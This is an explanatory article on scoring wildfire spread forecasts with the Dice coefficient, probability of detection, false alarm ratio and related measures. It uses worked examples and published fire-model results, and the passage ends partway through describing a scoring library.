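# Scoring wildfire perimeter forecasts with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, probability of detection and false alarm ratio

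## Predicted and observed burnt areas, and how they can differ

A wildfire spread forecast is a map of the ground that a fire is expected to have burnt by a given time. The line enclosing that ground is the predicted perimeter. After that time, an analyst can map the ground that actually burnt and measure how much the two areas overlap. Researchers often report the result as three numbers. The Sørensen–Dice coefficient (Dice) measures overall agreement, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The probability of detection (POD) is the share of the observed burnt area that the forecast predicted would burn. The false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of the predicted burnt area that did not burn.

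### What a spread model takes in and puts out

A spread model starts from an ignition point for a new fire or the current perimeter for an older one. It also needs data on what drives the fire's spread, chiefly wind, fuel and terrain. Fox-Hughes, Bridge and colleagues, in *An evaluation of wildland fire simulators used operationally in Australia*, gave their simulators maps of fuel and topography and hourly values of temperature, humidity, wind speed and wind direction. They also included a drought factor, which indicates how much of the forest fuel is available to burn, and, for grassland, a measure of how far the grass had dried out.

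The simulator uses a set of formulas to turn these local conditions into a rate of spread, then moves the fire front over the map at that rate using a second procedure, which varies between simulators. The Australian simulator Australis divides the land into cells, and fire passes from cell to cell. Phoenix and Prometheus treat every point on the front as the start of a small new fire and take the outer edge of all these fires as the next front.

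Fire models usually output an arrival-time map. Shaddy, Binder and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Algorithms for Wildfire Progression Reconstruction from Multi-Modal Satellite Active Fire Measurements*, define arrival time as the time from ignition until the front reaches a given place. If T(x) is the arrival time at place x, the area burnt by time t is every x with T(x) ≤ t, and the perimeter is the contour T(x) = t. A spot with an arrival time of five hours lies inside the six-hour perimeter and outside the four-hour one. One model run therefore gives a perimeter for any hour, and each perimeter can have a different score.

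### Who uses the forecasts

Fire behaviour analysts run simulators during an incident to see which way a fire is heading and how fast. Ettahri, Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026), in *DailyWildfireCAN*, name evacuation and the allocation of scarce resources as uses for next-day forecasts in Canada.

Placing crews is harder when several fires burn at once. Falconer (2026), in *AI's growing role in wildfire response*, describes a research team that predicts how multiple fires would develop under different levels of firefighting, then uses a mathematical model to recommend where to send crews. Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service told her that such work could help, but "I don't think we know yet to what degree". The Orange County Fire Authority in California is to test software that lets commanders model how a containment line would change a fire's spread (FireRescue1, *Calif. FD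 to test software simulating wildfire response*, 2026).

Agencies also need scores to choose between simulators. Australian agencies used several simulators, sometimes several versions of one within a single agency, and had no objective basis for preferring any of them. The fire agencies' council asked the national Bureau of Meteorology to compare the simulators on ten historical fires, and Fox-Hughes and colleagues found that none was clearly best.

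### Four areas from one overlay

For example, suppose a fire had burnt 1,000 hectares by the evening (a hectare is the area of a square 100 metres on a side). The forecast perimeter enclosed 1,200 hectares, of which 800 burnt. The forecast therefore missed 200 hectares that burnt and included 400 that did not.

| Area | What happened there | This fire | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
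| Hits (H) | Predicted to burn, and burnt | 800 ha | True positives |
| Misses (M) | Burnt, but not predicted to | 200 ha | False negatives |
| False alarms (F) | Predicted to burn, but did not | 400 ha | False positives |
| Correct negatives | Neither predicted to burn nor burnt | Depends on the map | True negatives |

The observed area is H + M and the predicted area is H + F. Fire papers use both sets of names. *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* (2026), for example, uses the machine-learning names in its day-by-day comparison of simulated and observed burns. Machine-learning papers also tend to write "recall" for POD and "precision" for 1 − FAR, the share of the predicted area that burned.

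This forecast was 200 hectares too large in total, but it also missed 200 hectares that burnt. A simulated fire can spread too far in one direction and not far enough in another, and these errors partly cancel when only the total areas are compared.

The four areas also don't show where the errors lie. The 400 hectares of false alarms might be a thin strip around most of the perimeter, or a single tongue of predicted fire up a valley that never burnt. An analyst would look for different causes in the two cases. In the State Mine fire of October 2013 in New South Wales, every simulator that Fox-Hughes and colleagues tested spread the fire too fast, and most sent it in a different direction from the real one, so the overlap was small. They suspected the weather forecast, because all the simulators had erred in the same way and the fire had burnt in complex terrain that a grid of 6 km cells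 describes poorly. They could see the shared errors on the maps, but could not have identified them from the areas alone.

Correct negatives need more care because their area depends on the map's boundaries. Our fire's predicted and observed outlines cover 1,400 hectares between them, so the correct negatives cover 8,600 hectares on a map 10 km square (10,000 hectares) and 38,600 hectares on a map 20 km square. On the larger map, the share of the area that the same forecast got right rises from 94% to 98.5%. A forecast of no fire would get 90% of the smaller map right.

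Dice, POD and FAR avoid this by leaving out correct negatives. Fox-Hughes and colleagues regard that as an advantage because the extent of the map is arbitrary, and Filippi, Mallet and Nader (2013), in *Representation and evaluation of wildfire propagation simulations*, also found no formal way to set it. Cohen's kappa, which some fire studies also report, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it counts correct negatives and so still changes with the extent of the map. For our fire, it rises from 0.69 on the smaller map to 0.72 on the larger. However, Filippi and colleagues point out that a simulation that correctly keeps the fire out of a valley has succeeded at something, and a score without correct negatives gives it no direct credit for that.

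### Where overlap scoring came from

The scores are older than fire simulation. Paul Jaccard published his index in 1901 and Thorvald Sørensen published his in 1948, both to compare lists of plant species from different places. The American ecologist Lee Dice had already published Sørensen's formula in 1945, so it carries both names. The overlap was the set of species that appeared on both lists. In fire forecasting, patches of burnt ground replace species, and the formulas stay the same.

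Meteorologists arrived at the same counts by sorting yes/no forecasts, such as tornado warnings, into hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives. In 1884 John Finley reported that more than 96% of his tornado forecasts for the United States had been right. Critics replied that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right more than 98% of the time, just as a blank fire map can be right about most of the land. Among the scores meteorologists now use instead of the percentage correct is the threat score, which ignores correct negatives and is identical to Jaccard's index.

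Perry and colleagues (1999), in *A GIS-supported model for the simulation of the spatial structure of wildland fire*, tested the fire model PYROCART on an uncontrolled fire that burnt 580 hectares of the Cass Basin in New Zealand in May 1995. According to Filippi and colleagues, Perry's team used Sørensen's index to compare the simulated fire with the real one. The team reported an overall predictive accuracy of 80% and found the predicted and observed burnt areas similar in shape, though in high winds the model tended to spread the fire too fast in some directions.

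### Forecast, reconstruction or imitation

Papers now report Dice, POD and FAR for three different tasks, and a score of 0.85 on one task is not comparable with 0.85 on another.

The first task is to predict where a real fire will spread next, which the scores seem well suited to measure. Ettahri and colleagues built a test of this from 2,440 Canadian fires between 2017 and 2024. Each model receives information up to a given day and predicts which 90 m grid cells will newly burn the next day. Their best model used three days of data on the fire. On fires from a year outside its training data, but in regions it was trained on, it had a POD of about 0.40 and a FAR of about 0.64, which gives a Dice of about 0.38. When both the year and the regions were new to the model, the Dice works out at about 0.30.

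Those scores are low, but they compare well with those of simple alternatives. Growing the current fire by one cell in every direction gave a POD of 0.27 on the easier test, and about 95% of the area it predicted would burn did not. The target is also hard to predict, because ground that had burnt on earlier days does not count towards the score.

A reconstruction estimates how a fire has spread up to now. Modellers need this continuous history to start a forecast, but satellites detect active fire in useful detail only a few times a day, through gaps in smoke and cloud. Shaddy and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated fires to fill in the history. They tested it on five fires in California and Washington, comparing its perimeters with those that aircraft had mapped in infrared within about two days of ignition. The mean Dice coefficient was 0.81.

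That is good evidence that the network fills gaps well, but it doesn't show how well the network would forecast a fire, because it had satellite detections from the period it was reconstructing. The Tennant fire of June 2021 shows how much it depended on them. Apart from a single detection, the satellite record had a gap from roughly 22 to 45 hours after ignition. The network placed the fire's northward growth too late and missed it, and POD dropped to 0.57. Dice was 0.67. Of the four fires, only Williams Flats had a lower Dice, and there too the satellites had left a large area without detections.

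Williams Flats still scored above 0.80 because the fire burnt through the blank area, as the network had predicted. At Tennant, the network also predicted that a gap in the middle of the fire had burnt, but it had not.

The third task scores a fast model's prediction against a simulated fire instead of a real one. Detailed simulators are slow, so researchers train fast models to imitate them. Shaddy, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching*, did this for WRF-SFIRE, a simulator that links a fire model to a weather model so that the fire's heat can alter the wind that drives it. Their fast model produces 200 versions of a 24-hour fire in about nine minutes on one graphics processor. Its representative prediction had a mean Dice of 0.87, a POD of 0.85 and a FAR of 0.07 over 12 test fires when it started from ignition.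 Dice was 0.90 when it started from the perimeter at 12 hours.

The "observed" area in those figures is WRF-SFIRE's own output, so a model that imitated it perfectly would score 1 and have the same errors about the real fire. That could be acceptable, since Shaddy and colleagues note that even the most sophisticated models deviate significantly from real fires within one to two days. Their score of 0.87 is a reason to use the fast model in place of the slow one, but only a comparison with real perimeters can show how far to trust either on a real fire.

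Some studies fall into more than one of these categories. *A Trajectory-Based Mathematical Framework for Wildfire Front Propagation in Heterogeneous Landscapes* (2026) presents a model that its developers adjusted to the observed fire over the first 12 hours and then ran unchanged for hours 13 to 24. A score for the whole 24 hours therefore measures the fitting as well as the prediction. The paper also scores the later hours separately, which is closer to scoring a forecast.

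A paper with "forecasting" in its title can still use data from after the fire started. *Wildfire spread forecasting with Deep Learning* (Anastasiou, Kondylatos and Papoutsis, 2025) predicted the final burnt area of Mediterranean fires. Its best model used data from four days before ignition to five days after it, and beat a model restricted to the day of ignition by almost 5% on two overlap scores. Anyone running the best model on the day a fire starts would have to use weather forecasts for the next five days, and those forecasts would contain errors.

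Fox-Hughes and colleagues took the stricter approach in their Australian comparison, using archived weather forecasts of the kind analysts would have had at the time. They simulated the Pinery fire in South Australia from noon on 25 November 2015, with a forecast dating from four o'clock the previous morning.

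## How to calculate the three scores and read them together

Each score is a ratio calculated from the areas of hits, misses and false alarms. An analyst can measure these areas directly or count grid cells of equal size, because the units cancel. In the earlier example, the forecast had 800 hectares of hits, 200 of misses and 400 of false alarms.

| Score | Formula | This fire | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
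| POD | H/(H + M) | 800/1,000 = 0.80 | Recall, sensitivity, hit rate |
| FAR | F/(H + F) | 400/1,200 = 0.333 | 1 − precision, 1 − success ratio |
| Dice | 2H/(2H + M + F) | 1,600/2,200 = 0.727 | F1 score, F-measure, Sørensen index |
| Jaccard index | H/(H + M + F) | 800/1,400 = 0.571 | Intersection over union (IoU), threat score, critical success index (CSI) |
| Area bias | (H + F)/(H + M) | 1,200/1,000 = 1.2 | Frequency bias, bias score |

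The forecast covered 80% of the area that burnt, but a third of the area inside its perimeter did not burn. The forecast area was 20% larger than the burnt area.

The Dice formula counts the hits twice because they belong to both the predicted area (H + F) and the observed area (H + M). The two areas add up to 2H + M + F, here 2,200 hectares, so their average is 1,100 hectares. Dice is the hits divided by that average, 800/1,100. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) explains it the same way.

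The Jaccard index counts the shared ground only once and is easier to put into words. A random spot in the 1,400 hectares inside either outline has a 57% chance of being inside both. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) point out in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* that Dice has no such interpretation, because it averages a share of the observed area with a share of the predicted area. For people who want something concrete, they suggest dividing hits by all errors, H/(M + F), which equals Dice/(2 − 2·Dice). Our forecast got 1.33 hectares right for every hectare it got wrong. The drawback of this ratio is that it has no upper limit.

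### False alarm ratio and false alarm rate

Most of the alternative names are harmless. *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (2011) lists several more for Dice, including "Hellden's mean accuracy index", all with the same formula. Anastasiou and colleagues note that F1 and Dice are equivalent for a yes/no map and report only Dice.

The false alarm *ratio* and the false alarm *rate* are different quantities, but both can be abbreviated "FAR". The ratio is the false alarm area divided by the predicted area. The rate, which meteorologists also call the probability of false detection, is the false alarm area divided by all the ground that did not burn, F/(F + correct negatives), so it depends on the extent of the map. For our fire, the ratio is 0.333 whether the map is 10 km or 20 km square, but the rate falls from 400/9,000 = 0.044 on the smaller map to 400/39,000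 = 0.010 on the larger one.

Experts also confuse the false alarm ratio with the false alarm rate. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, wrote "rate" where they meant "ratio", and corrected it in a *Corrigendum* (2009). They also surveyed 26 articles that had used either term in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007, and found that 10 used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They recommended stating the formula and considering "probability of false alarm" as a clearer name for the ratio.

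The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) defines the ratio in the usual way in *Verification Indices* (2022), but mentions a third version, in which some users divide the false alarms by the total number of cases. On the smaller map, that would give our fire a ratio of 0.04. A wildfire paper with a surprisingly low FAR and an ordinary Dice may therefore have used another denominator, and the relations below can be used to check this.

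### How the scores depend on one another

Dice follows from POD and FAR. Start with the reciprocals:

1/POD = (H + M)/H

1/(1 − FAR) = (H + F)/H

Their sum is (2H + M + F)/H, which is 2/Dice. Rearranging gives:

**Dice = 2 × POD × (1 − FAR) / (POD + 1 − FAR)**

For our fire that is 2 × 0.80 × 0.667 / 1.467 = 0.727, as before. Dice is the harmonic mean of POD and 1 − FAR, an average that lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers. The ordinary mean would be almost the same here, at 0.733, but the two averages differ much more when POD and 1 − FAR are far apart. For example, if a forecast covers the whole of the smaller map, POD is 1 and 1 − FAR is 0.10, so the ordinary mean is 0.55 while Dice is 0.18.

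The Jaccard index needs one more step. Its reciprocal is (H + M + F)/H, which is smaller than 2/Dice by exactly 1. Hence:

**Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice)**

Area bias is simpler. Dividing POD by 1 − FAR cancels the hits and leaves the predicted area over the observed area:

**Area bias = POD / (1 − FAR)**

These relations mean that only two of the three scores are independent. The scores depend only on the proportions between the three areas, so a fire ten times the size with the same proportions scores the same. Two ratios therefore determine all three scores: misses per hectare of hits (0.25 for our fire) and false alarms per hectare of hits (0.5). POD depends on the first and FAR on the second. Dice combines them, so once POD and FAR are known, a good Dice adds no further evidence in a forecast's favour.

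Readers can often calculate a score that a paper leaves out. If a paper gives only Dice and POD, then 1 − FAR = Dice × POD/(2 × POD − Dice). If it gives Dice and the two total areas, then POD = Dice × (1 + area bias)/2. For our fire, the second formula gives 0.727 × 2.2/2 = 0.80. If the paper also gives the observed area in hectares, readers can calculate the areas of hits, misses and false alarms.

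The same formulas can be used to spot a misprint or an unusual definition of FAR. A Dice of 0.727 with a POD of 0.80 requires a FAR of 0.333, so a paper that reports 0.04 has used another definition. Small discrepancies usually come from rounding. The relations hold exactly for one overlay, or for areas summed over many fires, but not necessarily for averages of separate fires' scores.

### Why Dice and Jaccard rank forecasts alike

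Dice and Jaccard are the one pair from which nothing else can be recovered, because each fixes the other. Jaccard is always the lower number except at 0 and 1, where they meet:

| Dice | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The two scores always rank two forecasts of the same fire in the same order, because one score rises whenever the other does. Hand and colleagues show this on three public data sets with four classification methods. As they varied the threshold for a "yes", the methods' curves crossed at the same thresholds under either score.

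Fire papers still often report both Dice and IoU (the Jaccard index). *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* describes Dice as placing more weight on the shared burnt area, and Anastasiou and colleagues call IoU the more conservative measure. Both descriptions fit the size of the numbers, but the two scores always rank forecasts of a single fire in the same order. Averages over several fires can rank forecasts differently. The main risk is in comparing one paper's Dice with another's IoU. Filippi and colleagues warn that the magnitudes of different scores are not comparable. For example, a model with a Jaccard index of 0.67 looks worse than one with a Dice of 0.80, though they have done equally well.

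Jaccard has one mathematical advantage over Dice, which matters when an analyst treats 1 minus the score as a distance between maps, for instance to group similar simulations. A distance should obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third map is never shorter than the direct route. Dice can violate this. If maps A and B show separate fires of equal area and map C shows both, the Dice distance is 1/3 from A to C and 1/3 from C to B, but 1 from A to B. The Jaccard distances are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which satisfy the inequality. The problem does not arise when scoring a single forecast against a single observation.

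### What each score misses on its own

A forecast can get a perfect POD by predicting that everything will burn. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, warns that more "yes" forecasts can artificially improve POD and recommends reading POD together with FAR.

*WildfireSpreadBench* (Gopakumar and Pannozzo, 2026) tested six models that predict where satellites will detect active fire the next day. (The target is detections in 375 m cells rather than burnt area inside a perimeter, but the scores are calculated the same way.) UTAE, a neural network that uses five days of data, had the highest POD of the six. With seven input variables, its POD was 0.97, but it flagged 16 times the observed fire area, so its FAR was about 0.94 and its Dice was 0.12. With 23 variables, its POD was 0.96, but it flagged 23 times the observed area, so its FAR was about 0.96 and its Dice was 0.08.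 Another model, ConvLSTM, detected only 60% of the fire with the seven variables, but it flagged roughly the right amount of ground and had a Dice of 0.58.

UTAE may still have learned something about fire. It gives each cell a value and predicts fire where the value passes a threshold of 0.5. Training weighted fire cells 964 times as heavily as the rest, which pushes the values up, and Gopakumar and Pannozzo accept that this caused some of the over-prediction. A higher threshold might have produced a more useful map, but they did not test thresholds chosen on separate data, which they name as the most important follow-up.

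FAR has the opposite weakness, because a forecaster can bring it close to zero by predicting only the ground nearest the ignition point, which is almost certain to burn. When Anastasiou and colleagues grouped their Mediterranean test fires by size, their best model had its lowest FAR, 0.045, on the four fires above 35,000 hectares. Nearly all the area it predicted did burn, but it missed more than nine-tenths of the burnt area (POD was 0.084), and its Dice score was 0.155. The training data contained few fires of that size, which the team thinks is why the model did badly.

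A forecast that predicts no fire has no FAR, since the formula becomes 0/0. Some software may report zero instead, which would look like a perfect score. It is safer to mark the FAR as missing and use the POD of zero to show that the forecast missed the fire.

Neither trick works on Dice, because it falls when either POD or 1 − FAR is low. But Dice doesn't show the direction of the error, which matters to anyone planning an evacuation. If we swap the misses and false alarms in our example, the forecast misses 400 hectares and falsely predicts burning on 200. Dice is still 0.727 and Jaccard is still 0.571, but POD drops to 0.667, FAR improves to 0.20 and area bias goes from 1.2 to 0.83.

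For the smaller fires in Anastasiou's test set, Dice stayed almost constant while the type of error changed. Dice was 0.586 for fires of 250 to 1,500 hectares, 0.584 for those up to 3,000 and 0.580 for those up to 5,000. Over the same three groups, POD fell from 0.76 to 0.64 to 0.55, while FAR improved from 0.52 to 0.46 to 0.39. The area bias works out at about 1.60, 1.19 and 0.90, so the model drew the smallest fires much too large and the fires in the third group slightly too small.

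Over the whole test set, POD was 0.49 and FAR was 0.40, which gives an area bias of about 0.82. The paper therefore calls the model conservative. That is correct for the total area, but the model overpredicted the area of the smallest fires, which were also the most numerous.

Area bias shows whether the predicted fire is too large or too small, but it doesn't measure its position. A predicted fire that has the right area but lies entirely on the wrong side of a ridge has an area bias of 1 and a Dice of 0.

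### Two methods on four California fires

*Generative Algorithms for Fusion of Physics-Based Wildfire Spread Models with Satellite Data* (Shaddy, Ray and colleagues, 2023) reports all three scores for two methods on the same four fires, which makes its results useful for practice. Both methods reconstruct a fire's early history from satellite detections. The first is a neural network, a later version of which scored 0.81 on five fires in the 2025 paper. Its developers trained it on 10,000 examples, which they made by rotating and shifting 20 simulated fires on flat ground. The second is an older method, a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary in space and time that best separates detections of fire from detections of clear ground.

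As in the later paper, the team scored each reconstruction against an infrared perimeter mapped from the air within 48 hours of ignition. The last column below is calculated from POD/(1 − FAR) and is not in the paper.

| Fire | Method | Dice | POD | FAR | Area bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobcat (2020) | Network | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 1.43 |
| | SVM | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.46 |
| Tennant (2021) | Network | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
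| | SVM | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Oak (2022) | Network | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 1.31 |
| | SVM | 0.77 | > 0.99 | 0.38 | about 1.6 |
| Mineral (2020) | Network | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| | SVM | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

The network's Dice scores for Bobcat and Mineral are practically the same, at 0.80 and 0.81, but its errors differ. For every 1,000 hectares that burnt at Bobcat, the network found 970, missed 30 and added about 456 that had not burnt. For every 1,000 hectares that burnt at Mineral, it found 760, missed 240 and added about 124. Its Bobcat reconstruction contains almost the whole fire but is far too big, while its Mineral reconstruction is somewhat too small and leaves out nearly a quarter of the fire.

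Area bias also shows how much of the error comes from size alone. The hits can't exceed the smaller of the predicted and observed areas, so the highest possible Dice score is 2/(1 + area bias) when the predicted area is too large and 2 × area bias/(1 + area bias) when it is too small. At Bobcat the limit is about 0.82 and the network scored 0.80, so nearly all of its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 came from predicting too large a fire. At Mineral the limit is about 0.94 and the network scored 0.81, so most of the shortfall came from predicting fire in the wrong places.

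The network has a higher Dice than the SVM on three of the four fires and a lower FAR on all four, while the SVM has a higher POD on three. Shaddy and colleagues report average Dice scores of 0.81 for the network and 0.78 for the SVM, average FARs of 0.23 and 0.31, and average PODs of 0.87 and 0.92. They conclude that the network is more accurate on Dice and FAR, but less likely to capture a fire's full extent.

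That reading is fair, but the area-bias column shows that the SVM predicted the larger fire every time. A larger outline tends to cover more of the real fire and more unburnt ground, so at least some of the SVM's advantage in POD may come from size rather than from better prediction of where the fire went.

Tennant is the hardest to judge because neither map is plainly better. The SVM has a Dice score of 0.80 and the network 0.78, values the paper rightly calls close. The SVM found 95% of the fire but mapped an area 38% too large. The network got the total area almost exactly right but missed 22% of the fire. A forecast started from the SVM's map would treat a good deal of standing fuel as burnt, while one started from the network's map would leave out ground that had already burnt. The choice depends on which error does more damage to the forecast that follows, which Dice does not measure.

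The case for the network is much stronger at Oak. The network cut FAR from 0.38 to 0.26, while POD fell by only two or three percentage points. Dice rose from 0.77 to 0.84, the largest difference between the methods on any of the fires.

The two best area biases in the table belong to the network at Tennant (0.99) and the SVM at Mineral (0.98), but neither forecast is especially accurate, and Tennant is the network's lowest Dice score. When area bias is exactly 1, the misses and false alarms are equal in area, so POD, 1 − FAR and Dice are all the same number. The network's Tennant scores are close to this, at 0.78, 0.79 and 0.78. In their 2025 paper, Shaddy and colleagues take misses and false alarms of fairly equal size as a sign that their model has no obvious bias. A model with balanced errors can still put about a fifth of the fire in the wrong place, as the network did at Tennant.

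### The performance diagram

Four columns are hard to read at once, and comparison gets harder with more models. In 2009, the meteorologist Paul Roebber published a diagram that addresses this problem, now usually called the performance diagram. It plots each forecast as a point, with 1 − FAR on the horizontal axis and POD on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. Because two numbers determine all five scores, the point's position also gives the other three.

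Area bias is the slope of the straight line from the bottom-left corner to the point. Forecasts with the right total area lie on the diagonal, over-predictions lie above it and under-predictions lie below it. The Jaccard index appears as a set of curves bending around the top-right corner, where a perfect forecast would be. Every point on a curve has the same Jaccard index and therefore the same Dice coefficient, so the curves can be labelled with either score.

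The network's result for Bobcat is at (0.68, 0.97) and its result for Mineral is at (0.86, 0.76). They lie on nearly the same curve but on opposite sides of the diagonal. Switching from the SVM to the network moves the Tennant result from (0.69, 0.95) to (0.79, 0.78), down and to the right, with almost no change in Dice. The same switch moves the Oak result from about (0.62, 1.0) to (0.74, 0.97), almost straight to the right and onto a curve with a higher Dice score.

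The Australian weather research partnership CAWCR explains that the best way to improve is to move at 45 degrees, finding more of the event while raising fewer false alarms. It also advises plotting a simple reference forecast for comparison. In the Canadian next-day test described earlier, the simple forecast that grew the fire by one cell all round is at (0.05, 0.27), near the left edge, and predicted more than five times as much fire as was observed. The best model, at (0.36, 0.40), is higher and much further to the right, with an area bias of about 1.1. It is still far from the top-right corner, but it improved on the simple forecast for both kinds of error while predicting much less fire.

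CAWCR's version adds a cross to each point to show the uncertainty in POD and 1 − FAR, estimated by drawing 1,000 new samples from the table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives. This method suits a long series of separate weather forecasts better than the cells of one fire map, because neighbouring cells tend to burn or survive together. Treating each cell as an independent trial would make the cross far too small.

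Machine-learning researchers use much the same plot, which they call a precision–recall plot. Brooks (2020) notes that the performance diagram is a precision–recall plot with the axes reversed, and Gopakumar and Pannozzo use one with curves of equal F1 to distinguish models that over-predict from balanced ones. Pocernich's *Performance Diagram* documents an R function that draws the background curves, to which the user adds the points.

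The three scores would be easier to read together if fire papers also reported the area bias, the ratio of predicted to observed fire area. Gopakumar and Pannozzo recommend that next-day benchmarks report this ratio along with precision, recall and F1. *A Graph Neural Network for Global Daily Fire Radiative Power Prediction* (2026) reports it as the "frequency-bias index", beside POD, FAR and the critical success index. If a paper gives only POD and FAR for a fire, the reader can calculate the area bias as POD / (1 − FAR).

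## Preparing the two maps before scoring

Before counting hits, misses and false alarms, an analyst has to choose an observed perimeter, match its time to the forecast's and put both maps into the same form. The analyst also has to decide how to treat unburnt islands, firefighting and ground that had burnt before the forecast began. Each of these choices can change the same forecast's scores.

### Choosing the observed perimeter

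Aircraft usually give the sharpest outline of a fire. The USDA Forest Service runs the National Infrared Operations programme (NIROPS), whose aircraft scan large fires at night. Interpreters on the ground then draw the perimeter from the infrared images. Shaddy and colleagues scored their four California fires against these perimeters and report a pixel size of about 6.3 m.

NIROPS usually maps a fire only once a day, and bad weather or a shortage of aircraft can prevent a flight. Each flight is also charged to the incident, at an average of $3,000, according to the US National Interagency Fire Center's *2026 IAA and NIROPS FAQs* (2026). Small fires are therefore less likely to have an infrared perimeter, so a test set built from these perimeters will over-represent large fires.

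The aircraft detect heat rather than burnt ground. According to Wildfire Today, the interpreters' maps show the edge of the detected heat, areas inside it with little or no heat, and spot fires outside the main perimeter, usually started by embers. An analyst who leaves the spot fires out of the observed area will count any correct prediction of them as a false alarm.

In *2021 Caldor Fire*, Costes, Farguell Caus and Kochanski (2026) prepared 21 NIROPS perimeters of a large California fire for FireBench, an open-source Python library for comparing fire models. They extracted the perimeter from each file by hand, then checked its area against the interpreter's acreage where the report gave one. This quick check would reveal a missing polygon or the wrong file.

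Satellites detect more fires, but in less detail. The VIIRS sensor detects active fire in pixels 375 m across, or about 14 hectares each. Each satellite carrying it passes over the contiguous United States at least twice a day, according to CIRA's *VIIRS Active Fire Quick Guide* (2022), but the software masks out areas under thick cloud. A big fire can make its own cloud. On 6 September 2020, a storm cloud that formed over California's Creek fire blocked all VIIRS detections of it, as Coffield, McCabe and colleagues show on a NASA poster.

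A detection shows that a place was burning when the satellite passed. Ground that caught fire and cooled between passes may leave no detection, so a map of the burnt area has to fill the gaps between detected points. NASA's Fire Event Data Suite (FEDS) does this every 12 hours by drawing an "alpha shape", an outline around the points that can follow their larger indentations. The perimeters have the same resolution and location errors as the detections, according to FEDS's *Data Overview*.

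Those errors can noticeably lower the scores of even a perfect forecast. Suppose a forecast of a round 1,000-hectare fire is perfect, but the observed outline is half a VIIRS pixel too far out all the way round. The observed area is then 1,221 hectares, POD is 0.82 and Dice is 0.90. The same error would lower both scores more for a smaller fire.

Published checks of satellite perimeters often test size, which is easier to get right than location. *Consistent, high-accuracy mapping of daily and sub-daily wildfire growth with satellite observations* reports very close agreement (R² = 0.97) between VIIRS-based fire sizes and agency records in California, but a perimeter of the right size in the wrong place would pass that test. According to FEDS's *Near Real Time Data*, Chen and colleagues compared the final FEDS perimeters with California's official year-end perimeters, but a good match at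 the end of a fire doesn't show that the earlier perimeters were right.

Final agency perimeters have the same limitation. *Evaluating wildfire simulators using historical fire data* (Milne, Kelso and colleagues, 2014) tested the Australis simulator on a fire of about 18,000 hectares near Boorabbin National Park in Western Australia. In the official reconstruction, the final perimeter came from satellite images with pixels smaller than 20 m, but the intermediate perimeters came from firefighters' memories and a few photographs. A forecast's score at an intermediate hour of that fire therefore depends partly on how accurate those memories were.

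The labels in the Canadian next-day test start from final burnt-area maps and use satellite detections to estimate the day on which each 90 m cell burnt, so the daily edges are not necessarily accurate to 90 m. Ettahri and colleagues tested how much this mattered by changing the labels and rescoring the same predictions from two models. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Widening the observed growth by one cell raised the score from 0.246 to 0.265 for one model and from 0.243 to 0.266 for the other. Part of that rise is automatic, because predictions are more likely to overlap a larger area of observed growth. The models also swapped rank, but the gaps between them were too small to mean much, and a ranking that depends on one cell of edge error is not worth reporting.

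### Matching the times

The forecast and observed perimeters must be for the same moment. Suppose a 1,000-hectare fire is growing by 100 hectares an hour, and a perfect forecast puts it at 1,200 hectares in two hours. If the aircraft mapping the fire passed an hour later than the observed perimeter's time stamp, that perimeter covers 1,300 hectares. The forecast appears to have missed 100 hectares, and POD falls to 0.92. If the aircraft passed an hour early, the observed perimeter covers 1,100 hectares, so the forecast appears to have 100 hectares of false alarms and FAR rises to 0.08.

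The time stamp on a file may not be the time of observation. Paulvannan Kanmani, Esparza and Mostafavi (2026), in *FireGraphNet*, used FEDS perimeters to train a model that predicts the next 12 hours of growth. They explain that the stamps are half-day labels, so a perimeter stamped 12:00 UTC comes from the satellite pass at about 13:30 local time, roughly 8.5 hours later. The offset doesn't affect their training labels, because the starting and ending perimeters share it. It would badly distort the score of a simulation run to 12:00 UTC and compared with the perimeter with that stamp.

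Time zones cause similar errors. NIROPS mapped the Tennant fire at 06:05 UTC on 30 June 2021, which was 23:05 on 29 June in California. Costes and colleagues took the time of each Caldor perimeter from the imaging report, which is safer than relying on the file's date.

Once the true time is known, the analyst can match it by drawing the contour for that exact minute from an arrival-time map instead of using the nearest hourly output.

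Final perimeters are harder to match because the time when the fire stopped spreading may be unknown. Filippi and colleagues list several possible times to end the simulation, including when the simulated area equals the observed area. That rule forces the area bias to 1, so the bias can't show whether the model spreads fire too fast or too slowly. Another option is to stop when the simulated and observed burned areas agree best, which selects the highest score available. Neither rule gives a forecast score, because a forecaster couldn't have known when to stop. Scores based on arrival times depend less on a single moment.

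### Projection, grid and valid outlines

To measure areas, the analyst needs an equal-area projection, in which a hectare takes up the same amount of map everywhere. Web Mercator, which most online maps use, enlarges areas by about 1.6 times at the latitude of the Caldor fire and by four times at 60° N. This hardly changes Dice, POD or FAR for a single fire, because the hits, misses and false alarms all grow by nearly the same factor. But the areas in hectares will be wrong, and if the analyst adds them up over many fires, those farther north will count for too much.

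FireBench has one pair of functions for outlines and another for grids. Its Dice function for outlines works as follows:

1. It converts both perimeters to the same equal-area projection. The user can choose one for the contiguous United States, Europe, Canada or the whole world, and the function rejects any other.
2. It finds the overlap of the two perimeters and measures its area.
3. It doubles that area and divides by the sum of the two perimeters' areas.
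4. It limits the result to between 0 and 1.

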